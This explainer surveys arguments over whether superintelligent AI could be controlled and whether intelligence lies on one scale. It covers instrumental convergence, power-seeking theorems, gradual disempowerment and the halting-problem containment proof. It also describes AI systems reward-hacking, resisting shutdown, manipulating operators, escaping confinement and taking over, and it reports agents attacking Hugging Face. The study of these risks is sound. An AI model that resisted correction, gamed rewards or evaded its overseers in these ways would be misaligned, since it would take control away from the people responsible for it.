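# Whether superintelligent AI would be hard to control, and whether intelligence is a single scale that can be extrapolated

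## What superintelligence, control and a single scale mean

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks that matter. Many AI researchers argue that people would struggle to control such a system. Critics reply that this argument treats intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising past the human level. Some critics believe no such quantity exists, while others believe the physical world would limit what a mind could do with more intelligence. Physicists and psychologists have argued on more than one side.

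The dispute is decades old, but it reached a wide audience in autumn 2026. In September, staff at the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could kill all humans, days after leaders of its rival OpenAI had voiced alarm, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander then argued about the issue in public letters, starting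 with Pinker's *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026).

The AI systems of late 2026 write software, work in dozens of languages and do original mathematics. An internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow (Alexander, 2026, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*). But the same system can still be far better than people at one task and worse at another.

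### Superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

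Many writers now use the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which calls a mind superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Sotos (2021), *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*). Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* requires a superintelligence to be much smarter than the most gifted people "in practically every field", and counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. A third version refers to "many very general cognitive domains", and Bostrom concedes that it is vague. Wilks (2019) explains that the definition has to cover multiple domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, such as arithmetic and chess, without being considered superintelligent.

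All these definitions compare a machine with people one domain at a time. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, draws the comparison as a radar chart, with a circle for human performance and a spoke for each of 20 domains but none for intelligence itself. A hypothetical superintelligence exceeds human performance on all but three spokes. A "savant", Sotos's word for software such as a calculator or a protein-folding predictor, exceeds it on two.

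Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since long before the present systems existed, works in a similar way. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, sorts performance within a domain into five grades:

- optimal, where nobody could do better
- strongly superhuman, meaning better than all humans by a significant margin
- weakly superhuman, meaning better than all humans most of the time and than most humans all of the time
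- par-human, or about as good as most humans
- subhuman.

A superintelligence is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. "Optimal" covers games like noughts and crosses, where perfect play earns a draw and more intelligence can't improve on it. Yudkowsky gives no rule for adding these grades into a total.

*Superintelligence 5: Forms of Superintelligence*, a set of reading-group notes, summarises three forms that Bostrom also distinguishes. A speed superintelligence thinks much as people do but far faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best at tasks that divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, but is not necessarily better or faster at the things humans can do. This last form fits awkwardly with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, since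 a machine could have it and still fail to beat people in most human domains. The three forms differ in kind, although Bostrom thinks each could eventually produce the others.

Good's paper puts a monetary value on the ultraintelligent machine. It cites an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and suggests valuing the machine at a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". Good adds that it is uncertain whether this value would be positive or negative, because the machine might make the human race redundant.

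So a person can use the word superintelligence without believing that intelligence has a unit of measurement. The definitions do need a list of domains, but "virtually all domains of interest" doesn't specify one. If someone counts mathematics as fifty domains and social life as one, a machine that excels only at mathematics will look close to superintelligent. People who agree on every test result could therefore disagree about whether a system is superintelligent.

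### Control and alignment

Control here means people's lasting ability to direct, correct, restrict or shut down an AI system. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Oversight means that people, or tools they trust, check what an AI does and correct it. Control and alignment can each exist without the other, though writers on the subject often conflate them.

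Sotos argues that an AI with hostile goals poses no threat, however clever it is, if it runs on a computer with no connection to anything. Sotos calls such a system "de-efferented", a medical term for a patient who is conscious but cannot move or speak. People have complete control of it even though it shares none of their aims, but they cannot use it. Sotos counts words as a way of acting on the world, because words move people to act, so a machine that answers questions is already connected. A more ordinary case is an AI that cheats at its task. It is misaligned, but its operator still has control as long as they can notice the cheating and switch it off.

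In the opposite case, an AI runs a country's power grid exactly as the residents would wish, but nobody can overrule it or turn it off any more. The residents have alignment without control. They may live well for years, but they have no remedy if the designers got part of the AI's goals wrong or if the residents change their minds about what they want. The main reason to want control over a system that seems well aligned is that it lets people recover from their mistakes about alignment.

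Good's paper combines control and alignment in an early and rather odd way. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Control would depend on the machine's cooperation, so some alignment would have to come first. Alan Turing was blunter in 1951, when he expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and, at some stage, "to take control" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser 2012).

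*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument* maps the reasoning of Bostrom's book, which has separate premises about a superintelligence's power and its goals. The first is that a superintelligence would be able, by thought and physical action, to take control of anything on earth it could use, including people. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that cognitive abilities are largely independent of a system's final goals, so a very capable system need not have good aims. A critic who rejects only the premise about power may think a badly aligned superintelligence would be a nuisance that people could contain, while one who rejects only the orthogonality thesis may expect people to lose control but not mind very much.

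### The line drawing of minds

The critics use "a single scale" to mean the idea that all minds can be placed on one line, from less to more intelligent. The best-known picture of this idea is a drawing Yudkowsky used in lectures on the intelligence explosion. *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes two versions. The first shows intelligence as it appears in everyday life, with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. In the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left, the last two almost touching, and the line continues a long way to the right. Yudkowsky would put a machine such as a "Jupiter brain", an imaginary planet-sized computer, in that empty stretch.

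Yudkowsky meant the drawing to correct a parochial view. People deal socially only with other people, so the differences between them look enormous. But Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and in "the space of brain designs" they are far closer to each other than either is to a chimpanzee. On this view, Einstein marks no natural upper limit. When Yudkowsky showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged "way off on the right".

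The drawing also implies that AI could go from average human ability to Einstein's very quickly, as Alexander (2017) explains in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. Suppose AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030. Evenly spaced milestones would put it at an average person's level in 2040 and Einstein's in 2050. But if the average person and Einstein are almost at the same point on the scale, AI might reach the first level on 1 January 2040 and the second on 2 January. People would then have almost no time to study a system of roughly human ability before facing one well beyond it.

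Alexander found this convincing until the researcher Katja Grace collected evidence against it. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and Grace found similarly slow progress across the human range in many other fields. Go programs improved gradually for a long time before making a large jump with AlphaGo in 2016. Grace's explanation is that harmful mutations can produce wide differences in performance between brains of nearly the same design, much as one broken part can ruin a good engine. If that is right, similar design is weak evidence of similar ability, so Yudkowsky's drawing, which is about design, does little to show that people are close in ability.

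Alexander suggested that the human range might be huge after all. On an invented "zoological IQ", a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. AI would then spend a long time inside the human range. Less comfortingly, evolution got from chimpanzees to humans quickly, which on this scale would suggest that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists.

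The line in the drawing has no unit, so nobody can check its spacing from the drawing alone. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, compared the distances without a formal unit in *The range of human intelligence*. Alexander tried a rough stand-in, the encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size. It is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. By subtraction, the step from chimpanzee to human (5) is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee (2). By division, it is smaller (a factor of three against a factor of five). The order of the animals is the same either way, but the claim about speed depends on how the gaps compare.

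Other critics reject the order as well, at least when AI is placed on the same line as humans. A 2025 forum post, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, describes asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401, even though the model could program and speak dozens of languages. No human has this mix of abilities, so the post's author saw no coherent place for the model on a line with humans. One commenter replied that a newer model, OpenAI's o3, got the same request right. Another granted that the line describes current models badly, but expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. The line would work well enough for systems at either end of that change, but this reply doesn't defend it for systems in between, where a forecaster would have to take measurements.

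### Three questions in one dispute

People tend to argue three questions together here, although an answer to one leaves the others open.

In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane calls intelligence an evaluative concept, like morality or rationality, and denies that people, machines and animals have places on a single scale. Alexander replies by pointing to the general factor, the statistical component that scores on many different mental tests share. Crane also says that there is no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence, but this does not follow. Bostrom's definition compares performance domain by domain, so a machine could meet it even if ability across those domains did not form a single quantity.

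To extrapolate is to extend a measured trend beyond the observed range. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that formula, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the essay *Situational Awareness*, ranked successive models as a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a "smart high schooler", and extended the trend to human-level AI by 2027. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that both writers assume a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of intelligence, and that nobody has shown such a scale exists. Alexander says he needs to assume much less, only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the common-sense meaning of the word, that later models will improve again, and that at some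 point they will pass people. A ranking is enough to compare GPT-6 with GPT-3, but predicting when models will pass people requires a measure of the distance between them.

*Does more intelligence defeat control?* Bostrom, as Sotos reports the argument, allows that a superintelligence might be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above beetles, and could then foresee and evade every defence people set up. Sotos answers that even a brilliant plan may need things that do not yet exist, such as seven billion doses of a vaccine-resistant smallpox, and that people can act while the machine waits for those things. Neither argument depends on a unit of intelligence. Someone who thinks intelligence is a collection of loosely related skills can still fear a machine that is better than people at deception and at breaking into computers. Accepting a single scale is also compatible with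 trusting a well-guarded off switch.

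## The case that a far more capable AI would be hard to control

People who expect to lose control of superintelligent AI usually combine, as Bostrom does, a claim about its power with a claim about its goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith advises judging the two separately. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, describes the first as the claim that superintelligent agents (AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions) might become able to disempower humanity permanently, and the second as the claim that they might be motivated to do so. Carlsmith thinks it is reasonable to doubt the first claim, as many people do. But anyone who accepts it also has to accept that people would be relying on the AI not to use its power.

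Proponents word the full argument in different ways, but it usually has five steps:

1. AI systems will come to exceed people at planning, persuasion, research and hacking.
2. The goals of these systems will not be exactly the ones their developers intended.
3. Whatever the goals are, resources and continued operation will usually help to achieve them.
4. People will not be able to check work that they cannot follow.
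5. Attempts to correct a system or shut it down will therefore fail when they matter most.

Carlsmith has also written a more formal version of the argument, which Thorstad (2026) sets out and criticises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 powerful AI agents will be feasible and affordable, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive. He then argues that some misaligned agents will seek power over people and eventually disempower all of humanity, and that this will be a catastrophe.

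Neither version depends on the intelligence explosion that Good described. In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski attributes six premises to Bostrom, the last of which is that an AI will repeatedly improve itself. A sudden explosion would leave people less time to react, but the five steps could also happen over many years.

### From capability to loss of control

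Each ability in the first step threatens a different safeguard. An AI that is better than people at hacking could break out of the computer system that confines it. One that is better at persuasion could talk its operators out of switching it off. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has warned that AI could learn to manipulate people (Fortune, 2023).

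The second step starts from the fact that developers cannot write down everything people value, so they reward an AI for something easier to measure. In one of several examples Thorstad collects, a system rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to pick up keys in a game where keys opened chests. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines the same kind of mistake on a much larger scale, in which a superintelligence ordered to find a quick cure for cancer gives every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to test treatments.

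If people could spot such errors in time, they could correct them. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton doubts they could spot them, and that he compares the task to a five-year-old supervising an adult, except that the gap in intelligence could be much greater. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gives a similar example, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Interviews, references and work trials won't help the child much, because a dishonest candidate can do well in all of them. Developers face a version of this problem when they train models on people's ratings of their answers. Hinton objects that a system trained this way can learn to give answers people like without having the goals people intended.

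Engineers normally learn from failures, but Hinton argues that a successful AI takeover would leave no second chance. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity as "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). His comparison is a good reason to take a 10% risk seriously, but it isn't evidence for the estimate itself. Christiano, speaking alongside Hinton in November, went further and saw a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years.

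### Whether the less intelligent can control the more intelligent

Hinton also argues that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. In 2025 he could name only one, a baby controlling its mother, and proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts" so that they would protect people, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. A baby can summon its mother by crying, but it cannot correct or stop her. It is safe because she cares about it, so the example illustrates alignment rather than control.

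Critics have proposed other examples. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*, two letters to the Guardian, Withers and Burt (2025) accused Hinton of overlooking obvious cases. Withers cited theorists who deny that people are masters even of themselves, and Burt discussed slavery and political oppression. Enslaved people were no less intelligent than their owners, so slavery shows that force and organisation can overcome equal intelligence, but it isn't evidence about cases where one side is far more capable.

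Cegłowski's examples involve a larger gap in intelligence. Even a genius may fail to get an unwilling cat into a carrier, and in the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus that were damaging farmers' crops. Grace (2022) adds, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), that elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. These cases count against the idea that the more intelligent side always gets its way. But the emus only avoided defeat; they could not direct the soldiers or stop them from coming back, as control would require.

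Nation states and large corporations are a better test, because they can plan, invent and do harm on a scale that no individual can match. In *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, Bowkis (2025) argues that people have nonetheless steered them mostly to human benefit, if imperfectly. Bowkis concedes that this has worked only when people acted through a similarly powerful body, as when states impose sanctions or the European Union regulates social media companies. The equivalent for AI would be to set one system against another. In a method called debate, for instance, two equally capable models argue in front of a human judge. This works only if exposing an opponent's lie is easier than fooling the judge.

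People inside states and corporations can also refuse an order, leak a document or resign, but an AI system has no such people inside it. However, Bowkis mentions an argument by Belrose and Pope that developers can inspect and change the numbers inside an AI's network, a power nobody has over a person. Bowkis replies that even a small failure rate would be serious in a sufficiently capable system.

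Hinton's observation is therefore weak evidence. No animal designed the human brain or chose what people would learn, so nature has few cases that resemble the relation between developers and an AI. The examples of successful control over something more capable are real, but they relied on arrangements that people would have to rebuild for AI.

### Goals that help with almost any other goal

The third step is meant to explain why a system with a harmless goal would come into conflict with people. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used ideas from microeconomics to argue that any efficient system that pursues a goal will develop the same few subgoals, whatever its main goal is. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that nobody has to program these subgoals in, because being disabled would stop a system from making further progress towards almost any objective.

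Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. By his definition, some things raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The usual example is staying in operation, since a robot that has been shut down can't fetch coffee. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists several more, including resources, information, better thinking and open options. An agent also has a reason to protect its goals from change. An AI whose current goal is to produce paperclips has a reason to stop anyone from making it dislike them, because the world would then probably end up with fewer paperclips. Tarsney suggests that most or all of these instrumental goals are forms of power.

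In Hinton's example, a moderately intelligent AI asked to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide for their own benefit. But Hinton thinks that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, "because that's the way to get stuff done" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

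Pinker objects that this kind of fear confuses intelligence with motivation. In *We're told to fear robots*, in Popular Science, he writes that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to swoop down and seize cattle. On this view, people who imagine that AI would be domineering are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. According to remarks quoted in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, despots exist because natural selection shaped one species of primate. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun agree in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, noting that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy.

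Omohundro's argument doesn't assume that intelligence brings a desire to rule, so this objection works only against people who think it does. An AI could resist shutdown without valuing its own existence, just as a delivery driver keeps the tank full without any love of petrol. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and his co-authors say in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that their scenarios need no malice. They add that people may deliberately give an AI the goal of self-preservation, either because they would welcome AI replacing humanity or because they want a more human-like companion.

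Pinker and Bostrom agree that a very intelligent system need not have any particular final goal, but they disagree about whether one with a harmless goal could still be dangerous. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Pinker argued that an AI could endanger people in pursuit of some other goal only if it arrived faster than they could design safeguards. He called progress "hype-defyingly slow" and expected people to have plenty of time to make adjustments at every stage. Progress has since become very fast. Developers can still test each new model before they build the next, but they have much less time to learn from it than Pinker expected.

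### From useful goals to dangerous ones

More recent critics accept that power is useful but question whether an AI would therefore seek it. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents will pursue it. The strongest is that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Only the strongest leads to the catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument.

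Thorstad values fairness, the law and other people's welfare, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, although the money would help achieve many other goals. An AI with several goals could hold back for the same reason. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies this argument to self-preservation. Staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals but damage others, so predicting what the agent will do requires knowing all its goals and how much weight each has.

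*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more narrowly that if a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down early leaves the goal less fully achieved. This follows logically, without any assumption about what most agents want. The argument shows that early shutdown is a loss for any agent that counts the shortfall as one. But such an agent could accept that loss, as people do when they obey laws they would rather break.

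Some researchers have tried to settle the matter with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known result in 2021. They imagine an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power concerns only the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is the agent's ability to achieve its goal, averaged over the goals it might have.

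Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. An agent can't leave the shutdown state, so most shufflings favour avoiding it. Suppose, for example, that an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and that each is equally likely to be its favourite. The agent will then prefer to stay on in nine cases out of ten.

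The first of Thorstad's three objections is that an agent can resist shutdown without seeking to disempower anyone. Power, as the theorem defines it, would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales.

The second objection concerns how the theorem counts options. Suppose a designer replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has a hundred states and the outside world has nine, then by the same reasoning most agents will choose Dreamland. Anyone who replies that a clever agent would see all hundred states as much the same has given up counting states, which the original result depended on.

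Thorstad's third objection is that the number of possible goals is weak evidence of which goals a real agent will have. A person who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most of those options are crimes, but listing more crimes doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit one. Training shapes an AI's values much as upbringing shapes a person's. So how well training works matters a great deal, and the second step covers that question.

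Thorstad is fairly optimistic about training. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against Russell's picture of a superintelligence that takes its orders literally. It is weaker evidence that the model shares human values, because a system that only understood them could give the same answer. Cotra's eight-year-old would have the same trouble judging a job candidate who gave all the right answers.

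Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, asked what an agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. As Thorstad and Tarsney report, Gallow found that such agents tend to preserve their desires and keep their options open. But Gallow doubts that these tendencies lead to seeking power over people. Disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

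Tarsney takes a position between the two sides. In Tarsney's model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. Under several versions of this definition, an agent with randomly chosen goals tends to prefer more power. But no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such an agent will choose, because agents with different goals want different kinds of power.

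An example with ten possible outcomes illustrates Tarsney's proof. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's chance to 3 in 12, with each of the rest at 1 in 12.

| What the agent wants | Chance of success if it rules one outcome out | Chance of success if it favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 92% |
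| To get one good outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please should choose the first option, and one that is hard to please should choose the second. Nobody can say which option gives an agent more useful power without knowing something about its goals.

The difficulty disappears if an agent has a chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of the kind Tarsney models would do better with less power. Near-absolute power would be almost as attractive, unless obtaining it required great sacrifices or the agent already expected to do well without it. In a world where many powerful agents constrain each other, instrumental convergence might predict very little. The third step of the argument therefore depends partly on the first, because the more easily an AI could take over, the more reason it would have to try.

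None of this shows that a future AI's goals will resemble random ones, and Tarsney doesn't claim that they will. But Tarsney notes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, and neither Thorstad nor Gallow claims to show that the chance is low. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) goes further and treats instrumental goals as structural features for developers to manage, not as failures they could eliminate.

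### Agents that are not single-minded

Grace questions the kind of agent the argument relies on. A perfect "utility maximiser" always takes whatever action best serves one fixed set of preferences, so it would have a reason to control anything that could help, possibly every resource in the universe. Real systems need not behave like this. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It reliably tidies the house, but it never looks for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it pushes it to become more single-minded.

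Buyers might prefer AI of this kind. Employers often want staff who follow the rules rather than advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace reasons that if single-minded agents tend to cause damage, companies have a commercial reason to avoid making them. An AI's goals may also be short-term. Someone who mainly wants to win a timed game of chess has no use for a ten-year plan to gather resources.

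Even an agent with long-term goals has to consider whether taking over is worth the effort. Grace would like some romance, and controlling the universe would probably help, but trying to control it would be an absurdly inefficient way to find a partner. Similarly, an AI that wanted to increase Amazon's market share might sell people too much without finding it worthwhile to attack them. Grace also rewrites the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power and can do things no individual can. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity, so the argument must rely on some difference between corporations and AI, which its proponents should state.

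Some of this has dated. In 2022 Grace could imagine a future in which buyers mostly wanted systems that turned an input into an output, such as a description into a picture. Companies now build agents that plan and act, and Ma reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An agent can get around its operators to finish a task without being a utility maximiser. Escaping control during one task is still very different from wanting to run the world, and Grace's point about cost applies most strongly to the second.

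Of these points, the difficulty of taking over also depends the most on how capable the AI is. Grace accepts that taking over would be easier for an advanced AI than for a person and asks how much easier. Hardly any goal would justify a takeover if it remained very difficult, but many would if it became easy, because Tarsney's result would then apply. Grace concluded in 2022 that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but that nothing showed it to be overwhelmingly likely.

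### Speed, complexity and competition

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people would lose control of a superintelligence even if they had aligned it perfectly. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) describes meaningful human control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre gives three reasons why people would not keep this ability for long.

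One argument is that trying to control a superintelligence would put people in conflict with it, and it would be faster and better at strategy than they are. This depends on the disputed steps about goals, since an AI that did not object to being corrected would not be an opponent.

Aguirre's second reason avoids that problem. It is the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought, which would remain even if the AI wanted exactly what people want. Aguirre asks readers to imagine the chief executive of a fast-growing company who experiences only one week for every fifty the company goes through. As the newsletter Import AI describes the analogy, the staff mean well but can't wait for someone so slow, so they work around the executive and gradually take over decisions. The executive keeps the title but loses track of what the company is doing.

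A slow executive could still make everyone wait for their approval on a few important decisions, such as whether to open a new factory. But for each day the executive spent thinking, the company would wait fifty days, and a rival that didn't ask for approval would soon get ahead.

Aguirre's third reason is that strict controls are harder to keep because AI companies are racing each other, businesses save money by delegating more work to AI, and AI systems may spread without anyone's permission. A company with no competitors might operate safely for years by making its AI wait for human approval, so the argument from speed is much stronger when combined with the argument from competition.

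Aguirre concludes that advanced AI would "absorb" power, whereas a tool gives power to its user, and that the winner of a race to superintelligence would not possess it for long, if at all. Aguirre also draws on theoretical results about the limits of control. Aguirre allows that people might build a controllable superintelligence by expanding its abilities gradually and using formally verified systems, which have mathematically proven safety properties, but says this would require developers to reverse almost all their current priorities.

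### Losing control by handing over decisions

People could also give control away voluntarily, because AI makes better decisions. Carlsmith's talk focuses on violent takeover and sets aside this gradual disempowerment, which would not require AI to rebel. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* uses driving as its first example. Once software drives better than people do, human drivers will be at a disadvantage and may become rare. The same could then happen wherever people now use their judgement.

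The argument is that AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will assign most decisions to them. The systems will often be able to take further decisions that nobody assigned, because they will be good at manipulating situations. Once AI makes most decisions, people will no longer control the future, which will then be bad by human standards.

People could hand over most decisions to AI without being manipulated into it. AI Impacts notes that an AI might not have to make better decisions than people do if it is cheaper or faster. In 2014 Christiano expected direct control to become increasingly difficult in a world where machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a version that does involve manipulation, in which AI assistants give people biased information,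 play on their emotions and take on more and more of their tasks until the assistants effectively run large organisations.

The main objection is that people already use software that far outperforms them and have not lost power by doing so. A navigation app chooses the route, but the driver chooses the destination and can ignore the directions. This comparison fits tools that serve an aim someone else has set. It fits less well if AI also advises on the aims, manages the money and designs the next AI, because people then have fewer independent ways to tell whether it is doing what they want.

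The last step is also open to doubt, since people might like the future that an aligned AI produces, as the residents with the well-run power grid do. But people who later changed their minds might have the legal right to take decisions back and still be unable to do so. They would need to know how to make those decisions and be able to manage without the AI while they tried.

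## Attempts to prove that control is impossible

Some researchers claim that controlling a superintelligence would be impossible in principle. Yudkowsky observed that people use "impossible" both for a mathematical proof from stated axioms and for "I can't see any way to do that". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes this remark and aims for a proof. The best-known attempt at a proof is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021).

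### The halting-problem proof

The proof relies on a result by Alan Turing from 1936. Some computer programs finish and others run forever, for instance because they are stuck in a loop. The halting problem is to find a method that can take any program and any input and determine in finite time whether the program would finish. Turing proved that no such method exists.

No program can always determine whether another program will finish, because a program could run that check on itself and then do the opposite of the result. Suppose a program D could always do this. Someone could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to check whether that program would finish if it were given its own text. If D's answer is yes, G loops forever, and if it is no, G stops. When G is given its own text, D's answer must be wrong.

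Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could take any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something that harms people.
3. T only calculates and cannot hurt anyone by itself, so HaltHarm causes harm if T finishes and not otherwise.
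4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer also reveals whether T finishes.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Harm therefore cannot exist.

In symbols, Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T(I) halts. The proof doesn't require running HaltHarm, because the contradiction comes from applying Harm to it.

Pérez-Acle (2026) gives an example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a forbidden safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have not proved, is that no such number exists. Certifying that the safe will stay shut would therefore prove the conjecture.

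Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need the Harm program, so they conclude that containment is "incomputable".

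### What the proof rules out

The researchers proved that no single program can sort all programs into harmful and harmless without ever making a mistake. Publicity for the paper claimed more. The Max Planck Society headlined its article *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, and IMDEA Networks wrote in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that the researchers had shown control "would not be possible".

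The proof does not involve intelligence. HaltHarm has two lines, and the program inside it need not be intelligent at all. If the theorem implied that people cannot control a superintelligence, it would imply the same about an ordinary laptop, which can also run any program that fits in its memory. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people use smartphones every day without any proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they base this doubt on its adaptability and say that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

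The main reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, points out that engineers need to know about particular programs, not every possible program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Likewise, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have used formal verification to prove that an operating system does what its design requires, and AI systems now write some proofs of this kind.

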